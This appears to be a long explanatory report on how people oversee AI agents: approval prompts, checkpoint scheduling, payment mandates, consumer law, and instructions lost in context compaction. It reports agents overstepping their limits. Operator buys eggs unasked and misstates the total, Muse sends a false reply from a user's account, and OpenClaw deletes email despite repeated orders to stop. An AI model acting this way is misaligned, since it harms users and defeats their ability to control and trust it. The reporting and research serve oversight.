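Many people eventually switch the prompts off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

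Anthropic concludes that experienced users have stopped checking each action in advance and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and this approach would be reasonable for supervising an agent that edits files in a project with a full history of changes. It helps less when the harmful step is a payment or an email, which is over before anyone can interrupt.

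The data also don't show that interruptions prevent harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in about a third, and found the agent slow, stuck or excessive in another 17 per cent. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up after ten.

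Mitchell and colleagues cite an older reason to doubt that people can step in at the right moment. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues propose that companies train overseers to recognise their own fatigue, rotate the people who do the work and build deliberate pauses into the software. A business could do all of this for staff who supervise agents, but a traveller using an agent to handle two hotel bookings has nobody to rotate with.

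### When is a question worth asking?

If attention is scarce, designers have to decide which actions deserve a prompt. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual approach to Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist who proposed in 1999 that software should weigh the expected benefits and downsides of acting on a user's behalf. Interrupting the user is one of those downsides, so the software should proceed without asking unless a prompt would prevent enough expected harm to justify the interruption.

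A simplified version needs four quantities. Let p be the chance that the agent's action is right, L the loss if it is wrong, d the chance that the person catches a wrong action when asked, and c the cost of asking. Without a prompt, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. With a prompt, the person misses a share 1 − d of the errors, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L × (1 − d), plus the cost c. Asking is therefore better when

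(1 − p) × L × d > c.

Suppose an agent is right 95 per cent of the time and a prompt costs its user $1 in time and annoyance. Take d = 0.45, the share of unsafe requests that people refused with the conventional prompt in the invoice study. All amounts here are illustrative.

| Loss if the action is wrong | Expected loss that asking prevents | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.23 | $1 | Go ahead |
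| $200 | $4.50 | $1 | Ask |

The break-even point is a loss of about $44. An agent that asks about every $10 action wastes its user's time, and the resulting approval fatigue lowers d for every later prompt. If d falls to 0.05, as it did for testers who had already seen 50 prompts, asking about the $200 action prevents an expected loss of only $0.50, less than the $1 cost of the prompt. The action is still as dangerous as before, so it needs a different safeguard, such as a narrower tool or a server-side check.

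The wording of a prompt also changes d. The ledger raised d to about 0.76 but doubled the time per decision. If the cost of asking also doubles, the ledger is better than the short prompt only for losses above roughly $65. This estimate leaves out the legitimate actions that people refuse by mistake, which make every prompt more expensive.

The traveller's request, "Cancel my Lisbon hotel", fits two bookings. If the agent picks one, p is about one half, and with €180 at stake a prompt prevents an expected loss of about €40. Asking "Which one, the Harbour or the Station?" would be better than any request for approval, because she knows the answer, so d is close to 1, and the question takes no longer to read than an approval prompt. With a vague prompt such as "Allow changes to your bookings?", d is close to zero, so asking would be useless even if it took no time or effort.

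The rule requires an estimate of L, and agents don't seem to act on one reliably. In the maintenance tasks that Ji and colleagues designed, agents asked barely more often when a mistake would spread to other people. The harness could apply part of the rule instead, using ordinary code to require a prompt for any charge above $44, regardless of the model's estimate of its chance of being right. Losses that have no price, such as a private message sent to the wrong person, are harder to handle this way. A rule based on averages may also suit a company that handles a million bookings better than a person who can't afford one large mistake.

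### Spacing out the checks in a long task

Horvitz's approach deals with one decision at a time, but an agent may take dozens of steps, each depending on the ones before. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked when in a long task a person should check the agent's work. They first watched eight people use existing agents, most of which ran to the end before anyone reviewed the result. Seven of the eight people disliked this. If the result was wrong, they had to search the whole history for the first error, correct it and wait for the agent to redo everything after it.

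Small error rates add up quickly. In one of the tasks that Zhou and colleagues used, an agent put items in a shopping cart in eight steps and got each step right 87.5 per cent of the time. The chance that all eight are right is 0.875⁸, or about 34 per cent. After four steps it is still 59 per cent. If every step has the same accuracy p, the chance that the first error comes at step m is

pᵐ⁻¹ × (1 − p).

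Their model uses these chances to compare possible places for the next check, adding the time to confirm the result, the expected time to find and redo any error since the last check, and the expected time for the rest of the task. It works backwards from the final step, where there is always a check, and picks the schedule with the lowest total. More frequent checks take more confirmation time but shorten the search for errors and reduce repeated work. The checks come closer together where the agent is less reliable. In a five-step example where the first two steps succeed 70 per cent of the time and the others 85 or 90 per cent, a user who has verified step one should check again after steps two, three and five.

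Forty-eight people then supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5 per cent. Each confirmation was also 38 per cent quicker because people had fewer steps to consider. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the scheduled checks. This is some of the best evidence that people will welcome interruptions that are few and well timed.

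The time saved depended on when the agent went wrong. Scheduled checks reduced the total time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and about 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, which favours frequent checks. The accuracy figures also describe agents from 2025, and the same model would schedule fewer checks for a more reliable agent.

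Participants' own sense of when to check was not a good substitute for the calculation. Some wanted fewer checks on the shopping task because it seemed trivial, but the agents were less accurate per step on that task than on the image editing or the game. Participants were then frustrated when the agent made mistakes.

Two assumptions limit the model's use as a safeguard. It assumes that people notice an error whenever they look (d = 1), but d was far lower for the testers who approved dangerous commands. It also counts only time, as though the agent could redo any wrong step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems might need mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. In their shopping test, a person could find the wrong item in the cart several steps later and lose about a minute. If the agent had also been paying for the items, the check would have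 had to come before the payment.

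## Has a person agreed to what an agent buys or shares for them?

When the traveller booked the Station Hotel, she pressed a button that read "Book and pay €360". The travel site's record of that press shows who agreed, when, and to which displayed terms.

The record has weaknesses, since her brother might have been using her laptop and the site can produce the terms only if it kept a copy of the page from that time. But all the evidence comes from a single act, so nobody can claim that she agreed in March to terms she first saw in May. With an agent, seeing the terms, agreeing to them and buying are no longer a single act, because the user may give permission weeks before the agent buys anything and may never see what it is about to buy.

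### An old permission and a new task

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway.

The shop can accept this order even if its software is working correctly. Many websites use OAuth, a standard way to let a program into someone's account without giving it the password. Suppose the user connected the agent to the shop three weeks ago and agreed that it could search and place orders. The shop then issued an access token, a piece of data that the agent sends with each request and that allows those actions while it remains valid. When the agent orders the shirt, the shop's server checks whether the token covers orders, and it does. The instruction not to buy exists only in a conversation on the AI company's computers, which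 the shop can't access.

Let G be the set of actions that the token permits, and T the set that the user permitted for this task:

G = {search, order} and T = {search}.

The server checks whether an action is in G, but the user agreed only to T. Ordering is in G but not in T, so the order passes the server's check even though the user ruled it out.

| Question in a dispute | Order button | Access token |
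|---|---|---|
| Who agreed? | Whoever was logged in and pressed it | Whoever was logged in and connected the agent |
| When? | At the moment of purchase | When they connected the agent, perhaps weeks earlier |
| To what? | This item at this price | A kind of action, such as placing orders |

When the user disputes the charge, the shop has an order from the user's account, the AI company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All these records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The companies may even use different identifiers for the same customer.

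If the shop had issued a token for searching only, G would have equalled T and the server would have refused the order. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* similarly passes on the advice to give agents read-only access. That works well for research, but anyone who wants the agent to buy a shirt next week has to grant a broader permission, and might then forget to withdraw it.

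### Operator and the eggs

Something very close to the shirt example had already happened in February 2025, when Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, was testing Operator, an early computer-use agent from OpenAI. In a column that the NZ Herald reprinted, Fowler describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator needed to log in to grocery services to compare prices, so Fowler supplied the logins without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

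Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Fowler walked away from the computer and a few minutes later got a purchase alert from a credit card app. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag, for a total of $31.43. It then told Fowler the total was $19.68.

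OpenAI said Operator should have asked for confirmation before buying anything and had fallen short of its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the company also trained the agent to hand control to the user when a task required payment details. That safeguard didn't apply because Instacart already had Fowler's card on file and no one had to enter the number. Fowler had given Instacart the card for earlier orders, so it worked much like the old access token.

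The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists the purchase as made without the user's consent. Instacart could hardly have known that. Its order button had worked as intended, and the company could see only that someone logged in as Fowler had pressed it. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT an agent mode with similar abilities. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, it asks for permission before making a purchase and is trained to refuse bank transfers.

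### Laws written for screens

Legislators designed several safeguards for online buyers around screens. The best known is Article 8(2) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011. Directly before a consumer places an order, the trader must clearly display the main features of the product, the total price and the length of any commitment. The trader must also make sure the consumer explicitly acknowledges a duty to pay. If ordering involves a button, its label must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. Otherwise the consumer isn't bound by the contract.

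In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a hotel booking. A customer had reserved four double rooms through Booking.com by pressing a button labelled "complete booking", then failed to turn up. The hotel claimed €2,240 in cancellation fees. The court held that only the words on the button count, whatever the rest of the page makes clear. It left a German court to decide whether "booking" by itself implies a duty to pay.

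The directive doesn't explain what happens when the consumer's own agent presses a correctly labelled button. On one reading, the press counts as the consumer's, so the contract binds them. On another, only a person can acknowledge a duty to pay, so the trader can't enforce the contract. The second reading would protect consumers better, but traders would bear the risk of orders from agents, which they often can't distinguish from human customers. A court would probably prefer the first, at least where the user had asked the agent to buy something. Orders placed by tool call are harder still, because there may be no button. The trader must still obtain an explicit acknowledgement, but the directive doesn't describe what form it would take.

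Article 11 of the E-Commerce Directive, from 2000, requires online sellers to give buyers effective means to identify and correct input errors before they place an order. Most sellers do this with a page that lists the contents of the basket. If an agent has put the wrong size in the basket, the agent sees that page instead of the buyer. The seller has then complied even though the buyer had no chance to correct the error. The duty also doesn't apply to contracts made entirely by email or equivalent individual messages, so it may not cover an agent that haggles with a seller in a chat.

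The closest American rule is section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. The act's term "electronic agent" includes a shop's ordinary ordering software. A person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the effect of the error if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The official comment on the section gives a confirmation screen as an example of such an opportunity. The person must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from what they received.

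Someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a page with no confirmation screen is therefore well protected, but someone whose own agent orders 11 probably isn't, because the section covers an error "made by the individual". The user could argue that the error was their own unclear instruction, but they made it in dealing with their own software, not the shop's. Section 14 supports this reading, because it allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing.

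Buyers can still turn to the general law of mistake. It usually releases someone from a contract because of their own mistake only if the other side knew or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. An order for a dozen eggs, with a tip, would give a shop no reason to suspect a mistake.

| Rule | What it gives a person at a screen | When the buyer's own agent orders |
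|---|---|---|
| Consumer Rights Directive, Article 8(2) | A clearly labelled button, or no binding contract | Unclear whether the agent's press is the consumer's acknowledgement |
| E-Commerce Directive, Article 11 | A chance to correct errors before ordering | The agent gets the chance |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 10 | A way out if the shop's software offered no chance to correct an error | Probably no help, since the individual didn't make the error |

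### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

One way to show a shop what an agent's user agreed to is to send evidence of the agreement with the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with digital signatures, which are values that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The protocol also uses a hash, a short fingerprint of a document that changes if any part of the document does.

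The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two signed statements called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket. A Payment Mandate shows the companies that handle the money that the agent may pay for it. When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed description of it, C, with the items and the price.
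2. The agent drafts both mandates and ties each of them to the basket with the hash h = H(C).
3. A "Trusted Surface" displays the purchase to the user, who approves and signs the mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds the user's payment details. If the mandate passes its checks, the provider releases a credential for this purchase.
5. The agent gives the merchant that credential and the Checkout Mandate. The merchant checks that the hash in the mandate matches its own basket, takes the payment and issues a receipt.

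If the agent adds a second shirt after the user has signed, the basket becomes C′, its hash no longer equals h, and the merchant has to refuse the order.

The third step is effectively a confirmation screen. AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so it requires the Trusted Surface to run on ordinary code, without a language model. This restores much of what the order button provided. The specification notes that a traditional checkout page could often replace the whole procedure when the user is there to approve the final basket.

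AP2 adds more safeguards when the user is absent. *Agent Payments Protocol*, a guide from the payments company Worldline, describes a customer who will pay up to €250 for a pair of limited-edition trainers that go on sale next Tuesday. No basket exists yet, so the customer signs "open" mandates that contain limits instead. (The guide uses an older name, the Intent Mandate.) Open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so no other program can use them, and AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows, unlike an access token that still works three weeks later.

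On Tuesday the agent finds the trainers, writes the final mandates and signs them with its own key. The merchant receives these along with the open mandate. It checks both signatures and then tests the basket against every limit K₁ to Kₙ:

accept C only if K₁(C), K₂(C), …, Kₙ(C) are all true.

In this example, the limits would cover the product, shop, date and price, so a pair in the wrong size would still meet them.

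| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The final basket and price | Limits on a future purchase |
| When | Just before payment | Possibly days before payment |
| Who signs the final mandates | The user | The agent, with the key named in the user's open mandates |
| What the merchant verifies | The basket matches the one the user signed | The basket also meets every limit |

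### What a mandate proves

In a dispute, anyone who has the mandates and receipts can recompute the hashes to check that all the documents refer to the same basket. If they do, AP2 treats the documents as evidence of what the user and each company saw. This is better evidence than most websites have today, because nobody can alter the basket afterwards without the hashes failing to match.

It would also help in the shirt example. A merchant that follows AP2 must receive a suitable mandate before completing a sale. The user who said "do not buy" would not have signed one, so the merchant would have refused the order. The agent could have drafted a mandate and asked for a signature, but the user would then have seen the purchase on the Trusted Surface. The full headline of Fortune's article therefore goes too far when it calls the protocol "no help when it buys something you didn't approve".

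AP2 makes it possible to prove that a purchase was approved, but it can't stop an agent from buying through a site that doesn't require proof, whether that site belongs to another merchant or the same one. Operator bought the eggs through the website that Instacart's human customers use, with a card already saved there. Merchants will want to keep such sites open for people, so a computer-use agent with a login can avoid the protocol.

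A mandate can also be wrong before anyone signs it. The agent drafts it from what it believes the user wants, and the specification doesn't define how the agent works this out. If the agent turns "under $30" into a limit of $300, signing authorizes the higher limit, and the user's only protection is to notice the error first.

Even a correctly drafted mandate may leave out most of what the user cares about. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then gives up the checked bags by accepting an offer from the airline's agent. Every payment is within the limit. Wagman wants mandates to include trade-offs and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would be easy to enforce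 if the merchant's data marked refundable items, but "near the beach" would be harder. People also often discover what they care about only when they see an option that lacks it.

The strength of the evidence also depends on who signed the mandate. AP2 lets verifiers accept a signature from an agent company on a trusted list instead of one made with the user's own credential. In that case, the mandate shows that the company vouched for the user's approval, and the company may be a party to the dispute. One company may also play several or all of the protocol's roles. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or how customers can obtain them, so a buyer could lose a dispute because a valid mandate is missing. Some of this may change as FIDO, an industry body that sets login standards, standardises AP2 further.

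### Muse and the keyboard buyer

AP2 covers payments, but agents also share information, and people rarely have anything like a receipt for that. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, an online technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. He was selling a computer keyboard. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports what followed, based mainly on Robb's posts and a screenshot of a message from Muse.

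Muse agreed to a low price and a pickup, and gave the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account read "Yep I'm here!", although he wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account. Robb learned about all of this late that night.

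Meta has cast doubt on part of this account. David Singleton of the Muse team wrote that in earlier reports of this kind, the company had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb replied that Muse didn't ask him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Singleton's statement concerned other cases, and Meta has not published a log of this one. Muse's own message supports Robb's account of the false reply, but a model's explanation of what it did is weak evidence unless someone checks it against the actual messages. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) adds that Robb and the buyer made amends and that Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

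Robb's permission to handle the listing arguably included sharing his address, since people who sell things for collection usually have to tell the buyer where to come. But a person typing the messages would first have settled on a time when someone was home, and could have suggested meeting at a café instead. Robb agreed to a sale in general and left those choices to Muse, probably without noticing there were choices to make. Afterwards he told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him.

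He could have set that limit earlier. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can restrict Muse's permissions to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. But a limit such as "Marketplace, for one day" would have permitted everything that went wrong. A more useful limit would have covered sharing the home address in any service or task. The harness could enforce this without judging anyone's intentions, by searching outgoing messages for the address and asking Robb before sending one that contained it.

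The laws on order buttons and input errors wouldn't have helped Robb, who was the seller, because they protect buyers. A refund also can't undo the sharing of an address or a stranger's visit to the door. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen.

### Who bears the loss

Under payment rules, who pays for an unwanted purchase depends mainly on whether the payment was authorised. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority means that the cardholder made it look as though the other person had permission. Someone who logs an agent in to a shop with a saved card may have given the agent apparent authority.

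The rules for debit cards and bank accounts are stricter in one respect. If an account holder gives someone the means of access, that person's transfers count as unauthorised only if they are made after the holder tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. In the EU, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank, and banks must normally refund unauthorised payments.

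If a user told an agent not to buy something and it bought it anyway, the user can reasonably argue that the agent had no authority, and the bank can reasonably reply that the user handed over the login. The American definitions also refer to use by another "person", a word that doesn't fit software well. Kiplinger reports that banks treat an agent's purchases as authorised by its user. The article relies on Aaron Painter, whose company Nametag sells identity checks and would gain if shops had to verify agents more often, but the claim fits the wording of the rules fairly well.

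| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card number | Mostly the card issuer or the merchant |
| The merchant sends the wrong item | The merchant, after a dispute |
| The agent buys something unsuitable within its limits | The user, unless the shop accepts a return |
| The agent buys after the user told it not to | Unsettled, but the user has to start the dispute |

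Return rights partly fill the gap. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days without giving a reason, so they could return the shirt. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms for specific dates or food that spoils quickly. American buyers mostly depend on the shop's own policy.

Some companies offer more protection than the law requires. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Muse's checkout includes purchase protections from Link, a payment service. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* lists limits of £500 for damage, loss or theft, £250 for free returns, £500 for price protection and £1,000 for a refund guarantee. The article notes that the limits are in pounds although Meta launched the product in the United States. None of the four protections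 is specifically for an agent's mistakes, though free returns would help with some.

Wagman, a Harvard fellow and founder of Integria AI, argues that no current rule decides who should pay when an agent spends within its limit but against its user's wishes. The loss could fall on the user who gave an ambiguous instruction, the company whose model misread it, or the merchant whose agent extracted worse terms. Wagman suggests assigning the loss in advance, for example to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. When the card industry introduced chips, it similarly made the party that hadn't adopted them pay for certain kinds of fraud.

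By that test, OpenAI should have paid for the eggs. It could have added a few lines of code to Operator's harness to hold every order until Fowler clicked to approve it, while Fowler would have had to watch the screen continuously or delete the saved cards to prevent the purchase. "Book us a weekend by the sea" is a harder case, because the user could have said which weekend and the agent could have asked.

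For now, OpenAI avoids the question by having the user confirm each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched in November 2026, lets agents pay merchants only with this approval. Wagman predicts that the requirement won't last and thinks it shouldn't, arguing that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. That argument undervalues the agent's searching and comparing, which was all Fowler had asked for. Approval for each purchase also keeps the legal position simple, because the user was shown the price and pressed the button. However, users will bear the loss even when they press it without reading.

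### Proposals in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new obligations for digital services. The order-button rule is in a different law, the Consumer Rights Directive, which the Commission wants to amend through a companion directive. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, left open whether the main proposal would protect people who use AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, so the rules from 2000 and 2011 will apply for some time.

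In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. It is mostly a competition bill. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, the bill would require large platforms to let users delegate their access to agents and to make their services work with registered agents. Some platforms now block agents; Amazon, for example, has blocked Muse from shopping on its site. Companies that provide agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission and owe their users duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity that no contract could waive.

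The part of the bill most relevant to the shirt example is its definition of a "custodial user agent", whose authority must be transparent, documented, limited and revocable. Such agents would generally have to record their actions for users in real time. The bill would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop technical standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. But Fortune notes that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the shop's and payment service's records. An agent could therefore keep a complete log of the shirt purchase, and the shop would still have no way to know that the customer had told the agent not to buy it.

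The duties that Davis Wright Tremaine lists don't settle who pays for an unwanted purchase either. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

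## Can people see what an agent is doing and what it is allowed to do?

In the shirt example, the shop could not find out what its customer had told the agent. Customers can also read every message in the conversation and still not know which instructions are in the model's context, what is running on their behalf, or what the agent may do tomorrow.

### Where the state is

Graphical interfaces show most of what a program is doing and is allowed to do, and people take it in without noticing. A highlighted row shows what the next command will affect. A greyed-out button marks an action that isn't available now. A progress bar shows that something is running and roughly how much is left, and a settings page lists what a program may do from now on, such as use the camera.

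These signs are reliable when the program draws them from the same data it acts on. When the traveller clicks on the Harbour Hotel, the site can store that booking's number, highlight the matching row and send the same number to the server when she presses "Cancel booking". Screens that don't draw their signs from that data mislead people too. Many progress bars show guesses, and Citibank's payment screen indicated that the principal was going to an internal account when the bank's software, Flexcube, was about to wire it out of the bank.

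An agent's state is spread over more places. The model keeps no record of the conversation, so the harness resends the text for every reply. A model's context window is the most text it can process at once, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. When a conversation gets too long for the window, the harness usually replaces the older part with a summary. Many agents also have a stored memory, often plain text files that the harness adds to later conversations.

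| What the user wants to know | On a screen | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What will the next action affect? | The highlighted row | Whatever the model infers from the text in its context window |
| What can't happen now? | The greyed-out button | Depends on the tools, and on whether the model still has the user's instructions and follows them |
| What is running? | The progress bar | Tasks on the user's computer or the AI company's servers |
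| What may happen later? | The settings page | Approval settings, access tokens and instructions in stored memory |

Some messages in a chat transcript may correctly describe what an agent is doing and what it is allowed to do, but nothing keeps those descriptions up to date. Xie and Xie point out that a table or a list of results in a chat survives only in the scroll history. Similarly, after the harness has summarised the first half of a conversation, the user can still scroll up and read her original instructions, although the model may no longer receive them.

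### Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that an agent had deleted email from her inbox after she told it to wait. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program she ran on a Mac mini at home. According to Tom's Hardware, it was already archiving old email from some of her other accounts when she asked it to check this inbox too. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

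Her screenshots show the agent running commands to delete mail in bulk, one of them with the comment "Nuclear option". At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continued. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes.

The posts and screenshots are good evidence that Yue gave the instruction and that the agent acted against it. It is less clear how much the agent deleted. Fortune (2026) reported that it deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails. TechCrunch said in *A Meta AI security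 researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what had happened to the inbox.

Yue's own explanation is that her instruction was lost during compaction, the step in which the harness replaces old conversation with a summary. She wrote that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all of those she could find in its memory files, then added, "Maybe I missed something".

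Gadget Review's *Meta AI Safety Expert Loses Control of Her Own AI Agent* reports that the agent later told her, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This doesn't fit her explanation well, because the model should not have been able to remember the instruction if compaction had removed it. But her question may have contained the instruction, the agent may have looked it up, or it may have just agreed with her accusation, as models often do. The reply is therefore weak evidence either way. Settling the matter would require comparing the summary with the conversation it replaced.

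Yue could see what the agent was doing because each command appeared in the chat. But if she is right about the cause, she could not see that the instruction was gone. The equivalent in a graphical interface would be a checkbox that still looks ticked after the server has cleared it.

### How a summary drops an instruction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, describe the procedure formally. Let H be the conversation so far, ℓ(H) its length in tokens, L the size of the context window, and α the share of the window that may fill up before compaction starts. The harness compacts the conversation when

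ℓ(H) ≥ α × L.

With a window of 200,000 tokens and α = 0.9, compaction starts at 180,000 tokens. A compactor C, usually a language model prompted to summarize, produces Ĥ = C(H), and the agent then receives Ĥ instead of H. An instruction in H that is missing from Ĥ stops having any effect unless the user repeats it or the harness stores it elsewhere.

To test whether this could explain a case like Yue's, the researchers asked an agent to suggest deletions from an inbox and told it not to act until they said so. After 100,000 tokens, they compacted the conversation and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

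The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions and lost it in 75. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) and 28 of the 75 (37 per cent). Losing the instruction therefore made deletion much more likely, though the agent still left the emails alone in most sessions without it. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions instead of 30. The experiment shows that Yue's explanation is plausible but does not confirm it.

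*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) suggests that agents break rules mainly because of the summaries they work from, rather than because of their character. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked for something that broke it. None of the models broke the rule while the full conversation was in the context window. After the conversation had been compacted once into a summary, they broke it in 30 per cent of runs. Chen also had some models continue from summaries that others had written. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of runs after its own summaries but in 53 per cent after summaries by DeepSeek. Knowing which model runs an agent therefore isn't enough to predict whether it will follow an instruction, because a different model may write the summaries.

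Whether a rule survives compaction also depends on where it is written. Harnesses often preserve the system message, a text that developers place before the conversation, and rules there survived intact. When the same rules came from a user's message, violations rose by 50 percentage points. Most people can give an agent instructions only through user messages. However, Chen forced the summaries to be very short, which makes losses more likely.

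Estimates of how often instructions disappear vary widely. Wang and colleagues placed instructions in long conversations, many of them stitched together from shorter ones on similar topics, and found that compactors kept 17 per cent of the instructions on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, took 269 instructions from 44 real programming sessions and found that the next summary kept 81 per cent. The second figure is probably closer to what programmers experience, but the instructions that are lost are often the ones that protect the user.

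| Kind of instruction in real sessions | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to do the work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include prohibitions. An agent can also recover a forgotten feature from the files it has written, but an instruction such as "don't touch the old backup" may exist only in the conversation. The losses build up with repeated summaries. In one set of programming tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average and the tenth about two, even though the prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

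Users can make an instruction a little more likely to survive compaction by stressing its importance. Wang and colleagues found that adding "This is an important constraint" raised the share of instructions that survived from 9 to 22 per cent with one compactor. A change to the harness works much better. They had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of standing instructions, which the harness added to the end of every summary. More than 90 per cent of instructions survived.

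Such a list could also let people see some of the agent's state again. If the harness had displayed S beside the chat, Yue could have checked that "wait for approval" was still on it, much as people check a settings page. The list would not cover everything that compaction removes. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) examined a case where an agent had made a decision before compaction, and none of the three compactors tested kept it. The paper recommends preserving both the decision and the doubts it resolved, because an agent that loses those doubts may reopen a settled question.

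### Permission settings

An instruction given in conversation works only if the model follows it, but users might expect a permission setting to work regardless. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines how far that expectation is correct by reviewing 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions and testing five commercial agents.

The 21 proposals have three main aims. The first is to ask little of the user, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language. The second is to state the rules in a formal notation with an exact meaning. The third is to enforce the rules deterministically, so that the same action always gets the same verdict, instead of relying on a model's judgement. Twelve proposals pursue the first aim, eleven the second and twelve the third, but none fully combines all three. Rules in ordinary language are easy to write but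 ambiguous, and a model that translates them into exact rules may translate them wrongly.

Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Commercial agents did better on this, although some of their settings were hard to interpret.

| Agent, as tested in May and June 2026 | Control offered to the user | What Michael and Roesner observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, chat | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each action | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes went ahead without asking |
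| Claude Cowork, which works on a user's files | Approval for access to a folder | Old sessions kept the access, and the app had no way to withdraw it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval for every action covered by a permission | No way to approve actions in advance |
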